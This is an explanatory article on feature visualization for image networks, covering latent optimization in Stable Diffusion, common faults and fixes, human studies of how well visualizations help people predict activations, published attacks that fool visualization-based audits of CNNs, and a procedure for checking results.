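Published recipes usually give only the final settings, but *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* also shows what happened at others. Its method, latent visualization by optimization, adapts the loop to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which works on a compressed version of the image called a latent. An autoencoder uses one network to compress images into latents and another to turn latents back into images.

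Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimize the latent z and decode it only at the end. Backpropagating through the autoencoder at every step was about ten times slower in their setup, and the autoencoder's convolutions would have added more checkerboard patterns to the gradient.

They compared raw channels with features from a sparse autoencoder, which works on a layer's activations F instead of on images. It approximates them as

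F ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and most of the feature activations fᵢ are zero.

To make a starting image, the researchers steered the model towards the target. While Stable Diffusion generated an image in the ordinary way, they changed the layer's activations to

F + γ · max(fᵢ) · dᵢ,

where max(fᵢ) is the feature's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data and γ sets the strength. They chose γ = 50 for raw channels and 500 for autoencoder features. These values were high enough to suggest an object, but low enough to leave the optimization room to change it. For raw channels, a strength of 1,000 gave only noise or flat colour.

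At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion expects a certain amount of noise in its input. The program can therefore give the model

√ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε,

where ε is fresh random noise and ᾱ depends on the denoising step under study. Unlike Cowsik and colleagues' noise, this doesn't fade during the run. It made some images better and others worse, so the researchers tested most later settings both with and without it.

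Latents also need protection from extreme values. Most values in an ordinary latent lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder turns values outside this range into oversaturated, overexposed colours. The study introduced two penalties:

R_range = mean(max(|z| − 3, 0)²),

R_moment = |mean(z)| + |sd(z) − 1|,

where sd is the standard deviation. If half the values are 2 and the other half are −2, the range penalty is zero, but the moment penalty is 1 because the standard deviation is 2. The moment penalty also rises when the values vary too little, so it discourages flat latents as well as extreme ones.

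### What the sweeps found

Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned one setting at a time and kept each choice for later sweeps. They tested each penalty at weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5, and tested gradient blurring and transformations at four levels each. Most comparisons covered six raw channels and six autoencoder features, all from one layer. They judged the images by eye because the field has no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is.

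| Setting | Raw channels | Sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Steered starting image | better than random noise on all six | better than random noise on all six |
| Spectral filtering | better on four, tied on one, worse on one | better on three, tied on three |
| Total variation | weight 0.5 | off |
| Gradient blurring | width 0.5 | off |
| Moment penalty | off | weight 0.5 |
| Range penalty | weight 0.5 | weight 0.5 |
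| Transformations | mild | mild |

The starting image made the largest difference, since runs without one gave only noise. Spectral filtering, which divides each frequency component of the gradient by its frequency f, improved every case except a raw channel whose colours looked washed out with the filter on.

Raw channels and autoencoder features needed different penalties. Light total variation and gradient blurring cleaned up most raw channels, though one lost its feather-like texture. On most autoencoder features, even the lightest total variation weakened the structure, and higher weights left nearly uniform images. Scale could explain part of this difference, because the same weight has more influence when the target's gradient is smaller. But it doesn't explain why blurring the gradient also harmed these features, since a blur has the same relative effect on large and small gradients.

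Autoencoder feature 14 changed the most. With weak regularization, its image looked like a muddy crowd. Stronger transformations turned this into cable-like lines, which also appeared in the dataset examples. The moment penalty had the same effect, as did the range penalty without added noise. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that regularization helped the optimization escape an uninterpretable maximum. The similar results from three different regularizers support this explanation.

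The sweep over learning rates and step counts shows when to stop. With steady gradients, Adam moves each latent value by about the learning rate per step, so the rate multiplied by the number of steps gives the distance a value can travel. In the best runs, this distance was 5 to 10, comparable to the width of the normal range. At a rate of 0.001 for 100 or 200 steps, it was at most 0.2, and the images didn't converge. At rates of 0.05 and 0.1 for 1,000 to 2,000 steps, it was 50 to 200, and high-frequency artifacts appeared. The researchers settled on a rate of 0.05 for 100 steps, which takes about a minute on one A100 graphics processor.

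Such a short run could preserve the starting image, but it didn't always do so. For one autoencoder feature, the optimized images had clear diagonal strokes, while the steered images had no consistent diagonal structure. For another feature, the images at one denoising step were plain and resembled the starting image, and the activation was only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best step.

The exact values in the table may not transfer to another model or layer. Tuning settings one at a time can also miss interactions between them. For example, the total-variation weight was chosen with mild transformations on, and a run without them might need a higher weight.

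### A guide to common faults

When a run goes wrong, it is best to change one setting and repeat the run with the same seed. Otherwise, any improvement could come from a new random start.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard or regular grid | strided layers or transformer patches always meet the image in the same position | turn on jitter, and check that the shift changes at every step |
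| Static that appears late | too many steps, or too high a learning rate | use an earlier saved image, then shorten the run |
| Grey blur | too strong a penalty, or transformations that are too large | divide the penalty weight by ten |
| Saturated colour | values at the limits of the sigmoid or outside the decoder's normal range | lower the learning rate; for latents, add a light range penalty |
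| Repeated motifs | a channel objective rewards the pattern at every position | target one neuron near the centre |
| Border artifacts | shifts and rotations bring the image's edges into view | pad the image before transforming it, then crop |
| Different results with each seed | several maxima, or a pattern left over from the start | run an unrelated target with the same seed |
| Result resembles the starting image | the optimization has barely moved | check the activation, then raise the rate or the number of steps |

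In the Stable Diffusion study, high range penalties washed colours towards grey, and the largest transformations, with rotations of up to 45°, washed out the structure. If an image is a grey blur and reducing the penalty doesn't help, the transformations are the next thing to reduce.

Saturation also depends on the colour coordinates. In a pixel-based run, decorrelating the colours slows the growth of strong tints. If colours still reach their limits, a slightly higher range penalty may work, but some targets need the full range. Two of the six raw channels in the Stable Diffusion study looked best without the penalty.

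In an image for a whole channel, repeated copies of a pattern show that the filter responds to it in many places, so they aren't necessarily a fault. Dense, fine-grained repetition is more likely to be one. The Stable Diffusion study found it in raw-channel images made without transformations, and the mildest level of transformation reduced it.

In that study, one raw channel seemed to produce a house, but the same-seed test gave the same shape for unrelated channels, so the shape didn't show what the channel detected.

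If different seeds instead give different but readable images, the target may respond to several things. *Feature Visualization* offers a way to look for them by optimizing several images together and adding a diversity term,

−Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b),

where Gₐ is image a's Gram matrix and cos is the cosine similarity between two matrices written out as lists. After a rectifier, activations can't be negative, so each similarity lies between 0 and 1. Two images with identical Gram matrices get a diversity score of −2, and two with no overlap get 0. Olah and colleagues warn that the pressure to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes. It can also split a concept unnaturally. For a unit that detected balls, it didn't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

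### Software in 2026

Lucid is no longer maintained, and its owners have archived the project. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the last change as 6 February 2023, and AlternativeTo's *tensorflow lucid* page still marked it as archived in February 2026. Lucid doesn't support TensorFlow 2, so a researcher needs an older version of TensorFlow to run it.

The status of Lucent, Lucid's PyTorch port, is less clear. Its undated documentation describes it as under active development, but the newest release on piwheels' *torch-lucent* page is version 0.1.8 from May 2021. *PyTorch + Lucid = Lucent*, a modified version on GitHub, reports that the original no longer worked with newer versions of PyTorch and Kornia, an image-processing library, and had apparently been abandoned. But Ecosyste.ms records a later change to the original code, on 21 March 2025. The current source code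 is therefore a better starting point than the 2021 package, though users may have to fix incompatibilities.

Xplique includes both the Fourier parameterization and MACO, but its feature visualization works only with TensorFlow models. The project's notes on Ecosyste.ms recommend TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier, because some methods may fail with Keras 3, the model-building library used by later TensorFlow versions. A September 2025 listing gave version 1.4.0, from October 2024, as the latest release.

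None of these records shows active maintenance in 2026. For a PyTorch model, writing the optimization loop may be easier than repairing an old library, since PyTorch provides the Fourier transform, backpropagation and Adam. For Stable Diffusion, Szokalski and Modrzejewski have released their code, configuration files and the random seeds for their starting images.

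## Checking whether a visualization can be trusted

A run can avoid all of these faults and still produce a misleading image. To decide whether to trust the image, we have to ask whether it looks natural, whether it helps a person predict the network's behaviour, and whether it reflects what the network does with real inputs.

A method can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A random photograph of the right class looks natural but shows nothing about the network. Görgün and colleagues found an example of the opposite when they plotted the activations of ResNet50's penultimate layer for visualizations and photographs of five dog breeds. DeepInversion's images landed among the photographs of the right breed, although it was hard to recognize a dog in them. The Fourier method's images collapsed onto a single point away from the photographs. The plot is only a rough guide,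 because compressing many dimensions into two can distort distances.

FID and similar scores measure how natural the images look. Several human studies have measured whether they help people.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a channel of GoogLeNet and asked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The references were either real photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method. In the main comparison, nine references showed what activated the channel most and nine showed what activated it least.

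The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. If a person knows the answer on a fraction k of the trials and guesses on the rest, the expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2.

By this measure, participants got the answer from synthetic images on 64% of trials and from photographs on 84%. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

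In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs under the same conditions. Experts did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, channels picked for interpretability gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. But a participant can still answer correctly by looking for something that only appears alongside what activates the unit, such as the branch under a bird. The test photographs also came from opposite extremes of the activation range, which made the task easier than predicting ordinary responses.

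### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that depends more directly on knowing what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different area. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants chose the copy that still activated the channel more. Recognizing the photograph's general subject was not enough to choose correctly, since both copies came from the same photograph.

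The main experiment assigned 50 crowd workers to each of five conditions. People who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no references. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. These groups averaged 66% to 67%. All four kinds of reference improved accuracy significantly, but none was significantly better than another.

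Two simple rules did nearly as well. Choosing the copy that left the main object more visible was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so the workers' low scores probably weren't due to carelessness.

The experiment directly tested the main argument for optimized images, that they separate causes from things that merely accompany them, and people who saw them did not do measurably better than people who saw photographs. Optimized images could still have a small advantage, since each average is uncertain by 3 to 5 points. A fixed square also can't isolate a small feature precisely.

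### The MACO study

Fel and colleagues used a similar task to compare MACO with the Fourier method on VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT. They analysed data from 174 participants, each of whom saw the Fourier images, MACO images with or without the transparency mask, or no visualizations. Every participant completed 57 trials, covering 19 output classes for each network.

In a pilot, the squares were placed as in Zimmermann and colleagues' study. The less harmful square often covered only background, and people without visualizations scored 83%. In the final study, that square instead covered an object of another class or another part of the same object.

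Compared with seeing no visualizations, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it. Someone with a 60% chance of being right without visualizations would have about a 75% chance with the masked version and 79% with the unmasked one. Both versions also did significantly better than the Fourier method, which did not differ significantly from showing no visualizations.

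The Fourier images may still have been useful. The published differences imply that they multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise a 60% chance to 66%, close to the improvement that Zimmermann and colleagues found. The effect may have missed significance because the analysis corrected for several comparisons.

MACO's advantage is better established, but it has two possible explanations. Its images may have shown which features the network used, or they may have made the class easier to recognize. A person who recognizes a peacock can guess that covering the peacock matters more than covering a llama. The study had no group that saw only the word "peacock", which would have helped separate these explanations. It also had no group that saw dataset examples, so it doesn't show that MACO helps more than photographs do.

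Participants found ViT harder to predict than the other two networks. The chosen statistical model assumed that each visualization method had the same effect on all three networks, so it can't show whether MACO helps more with deeper networks.

### Ratings and descriptions in the VITAL study

Görgün and colleagues had 58 volunteers rate from 1 to 5 how well class visualizations matched a given word, then how well visualizations of hidden neurons matched image patches that strongly activated those neurons. Finally, the volunteers described visualizations in their own words without knowing the class, and a language model measured how close each description was to the correct label.

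VITAL did best on all three tasks. Its median similarity score for the free descriptions was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods', on a scale where 1 means identical. This is good evidence that people recognize what its images depict. But none of the tasks required people to predict anything about the network, and a photograph of the class would score very well. The ratings for hidden neurons also favour VITAL because it builds its images to match patches like those the participants saw.

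A second study, with 42 people, used covered photographs and ResNet50. For output classes, participants were correct 100% of the time with VITAL or DeepInversion, 93% with MACO and 90% with the Fourier method. For hidden neurons, accuracy was 95% with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. The class percentages correspond to 42 answers per method, so VITAL and MACO differed by only three answers. Görgün and colleagues report no score for people without visualizations, and the high accuracy for every method suggests the trials were easy.

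### Why the scores are not interchangeable

The Fourier method appears in four of these experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | Task | Without references | With Fourier images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | choose between different photographs | about 50% | 82% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | choose between covered copies | 60% | 67% |
| Fel and colleagues | choose between covered copies, with harder alternatives | comparison group | no significant improvement |
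| Görgün and colleagues, second study | choose between covered copies | not reported | 90% for classes, 87% for hidden neurons |

The networks, units and test images changed between experiments, and so did the amount people could guess from common sense, so these differences don't show that the method became better or worse. A score is informative only when compared with the other conditions in the same experiment. Ratings of recognizability measure something else and can't replace a prediction task.

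People could score perfectly on a prediction task even if the visualization shows a correlated feature instead of the cause, so we also need to examine the network itself.

### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. Their first method adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. A detector E, trained separately, outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for images produced during visualization. The circuit then computes

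B = ReLU(D − kE),

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

A = B + C,

where k is a large constant. With k = 100, D = 2 and F = 7, a natural image gives B = 0 and C = 7, so A behaves like the feather unit. During visualization, B = 2 and C = 0, so the gradient leads towards a donut.

The detector can easily distinguish visualizations from photographs because visualizations start as noise and never look like photographs. It was right 99.49% of the time. Altering the network's units could swap the visualizations of different classes or make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

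The other method works without a detector. It adds a filter to each channel of a ResNet-50 layer, with a bias so negative that the filter outputs zero on every training image. Optimized images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, so they can exceed the threshold set by the bias. If the threshold is 10 and the optimization reaches 40, the added filter contributes 30 and can dominate the gradient. With these filters in place, all 512 channels in the layer had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

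These attacks assume that an auditor uses a fixed visualization method, with no control over the settings or the starting image. They also require access to the network, so they are unlikely in ordinary research. But they show that two networks can behave almost identically on photographs and still have completely different visualizations.

Dataset examples can mislead as well. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, fine-tuned AlexNet with the loss

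αL_attack + (1 − α)L_maintain.

The second term keeps the network's outputs close to the original ones. In one attack, the first term pushes a channel's responses to its ten most activating images towards zero. In another, it raises the channel's responses to a chosen set of goldfish photographs until they appear among the top images. The attacks replaced many of the top images in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

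When Nanfack and colleagues tampered with a network to change which photographs most activated its units, the synthetic images hardly changed. One still suggested a cat when most of the top photographs showed goldfish. They warn that this doesn't show synthetic images are more robust, because the attack didn't target those images directly. If the two kinds of image disagree, that can therefore reveal some tampering, but agreement doesn't rule it out.

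In another attack, the researchers made the top images of selected neurons look more balanced by gender, while the measured unfairness of the network's predictions barely changed. An auditor who looked only at those images could wrongly conclude that the network had become fairer.

Someone can also steer a visualization without changing the network. Nanfack and colleagues point out that Engstrom and colleagues produced visualizations of their choosing by stopping the optimization early. A published visualization should therefore come with its starting image and stopping point.

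### How ordinary networks process visualizations

To see whether an unmodified network also treats visualizations differently from photographs, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations throughout GoogLeNet. They visualized its output classes, because there is no doubt about what those units are supposed to detect. At each layer they calculated

s = (r_visual − r_different) / (r_same − r_different),

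where r_visual is the average rank correlation between the activations for a class's visualization and for photographs of that class. The other two values compare photographs of the same class and of different classes. A score of 1 means that a visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do.

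The similarity score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a cat visualization produced activations no more similar to a cat photograph's than a pizza photograph did. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion is somewhat too broad. A visualization that isolates a cause should differ from photographs, which also contain backgrounds and other irrelevant details. Unusual colours or repeated shapes could lower the correlation in early layers even if the later features were right. But these differences don't easily explain a correlation near zero in layers that respond to parts of objects. For this network and the Fourier method, the result is strong evidence that an optimized image can produce the same output as a photograph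 through different intermediate processing.

The researchers acknowledge that passing the test wouldn't prove much. A training photograph would pass easily, and VITAL directly optimizes the distribution of activations, which could raise its score without showing what causes the output.

### What a maximum can reveal

The theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes* examines how much one can learn about a function from its extremes. It assumes that a user knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. The user then has to predict the activation f(x) for any other image x.

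Always guessing halfway between the extremes can't be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min)/2.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two extremes can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any function, there is another function that has the same extremes but for which the interpretation is wrong by at least this much on some image. The same limit applies to several simpler kinds of function, including monotonic ones.

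A case with two inputs between 0 and 1 shows the problem:

f₁ = 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂,

f₂ = 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂.

Two linear functions of two inputs can both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), yet at (1, 0) one gives 0.99 and the other gives 0.01. Both inputs would be at full strength in a visualization of either maximum, so the visualization wouldn't show which input matters more. If a linear function has only one input, its minimum and maximum are enough to predict its other values. A known limit on how quickly a function can change also helps with prediction, if the limit is strict enough.

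These theorems concern worst-case guarantees. They don't show that visualizations are usually uninformative, and people in the human studies predicted better than chance with them. Researchers can also inspect other images and the training data, so they know more than the two extremes. Dataset examples have the same limitation, because researchers can't infer the responses to all other photographs just from which ones score highest.

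### Regularization and confirmation bias

Regularization makes these problems harder to notice. When a frequency penalty removes fine texture that a unit depends on, the remaining outline may still raise the activation a little. The picture then looks convincing, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the unit detects shape.

One can test whether a smooth visualization leaves out something important by blurring photographs that strongly activate the unit. If the activation falls from 10 to 3 while people see almost the same object, it probably does. Blurred photographs may be unlike the images the network was trained on, which could affect every unit, so it helps to check whether other units in the layer lose as much activation.

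Tuning the settings by eye adds confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already expects. Suppose a researcher expects a dog, and each setting has a 10% chance of producing something dog-like by accident. If the researcher tries 20 independent settings, the chance that at least one picture looks like a dog is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Publishing only that picture would make weak evidence look strong. Real settings aren't independent, but the same risk applies. The earlier finding that hand-picked channels gave results similar to random ones doesn't remove that risk, because the experiment tested the choice of channels, not settings.

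Fel and colleagues try to reduce confirmation bias by showing each visualization next to patches of real images that activate the same feature, so that viewers can notice a mismatch. But a viewer who already expects a dog may see one in both, so it is better to show the pictures first to someone who doesn't know the target.

Feature visualization is easiest to defend as a source of hypotheses for later tests. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend it for exploration but not for confirmation. For example, VITAL's pictures for ResNet50's "pineapple" class suggested that some of the most relevant neurons detect groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, since many training images show pineapples among other fruit. Comparing the network's responses to single pineapples and mixed fruit would test that idea.

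This defence doesn't show that visualizations are better than sources of hypotheses that are easier to produce, such as dataset examples. Dataset examples did better than visualizations in one human study and equally well in another, where combining the two gave no measurable benefit. The case for optimization is strongest when a visualization leads to a hypothesis that the dataset examples don't suggest, and that hypothesis passes a test.

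### A checking procedure

1. **Fix the settings on other targets.** Tune the method on units whose function is already fairly clear, such as output classes. Then keep those settings for the unit under study, and save every result. This prevents the expected answer from guiding the tuning.

2. **Vary the seed and the regularizer.** Three seeds with the Fourier method, three with MACO and three with a light frequency penalty give nine images. A feature that appears under all three methods is less likely to come from one regularizer. If it appears only with a learned prior, treat it as a possible addition by the prior. Record each image's activation next to the range for photographs.

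3. **Look for different ways to activate the unit.** Optimize several images together with the diversity term introduced earlier. With a weight of λ, the objective is

   Σₐ L(xₐ) − λ Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b).

Suppose one image activates only the first of two channels, with a value of 2 at one position, and another activates both channels with a value of 1 at the same position. Their Gram matrices are [4, 0; 0, 0] and [1, 1; 1, 1], and the similarity is 4/(4 · 2) = 0.5. It helps to start with a small λ and check that every image still activates the unit strongly.

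4. **Compare real images across the whole range.** Use photographs that were not part of the training set, and include weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest. In Nanfack and colleagues' attacks on the last convolutional layer, the average rank correlation between a channel's old and new responses stayed above 0.5 even though many top images had changed. A wider sample can therefore show behaviour that the top images hide. It can also reveal mixed units, such as a ResNet50 channel that responded to both burritos and dogs' bodies.

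5. **Test a written prediction on new images.** Suppose the pictures suggest that a unit detects fur and not eyes. Take 20 new dog photographs and make two copies of each, one with a patch of fur covered and one with an equally large patch covered around the eyes. If covering the fur lowers the activation more in 17 of the 20, the probability of a result at least that good by chance is about 0.13%. Also compare the prediction with a simple rule, such as assuming that the more varied patch matters more. Then test images that separate fur from dogs. A furry rug should activate the unit, and a hairless dog should not. If the rug has no effect, narrow the description, perhaps to fur on an animal's head, and test it on another set of photographs.
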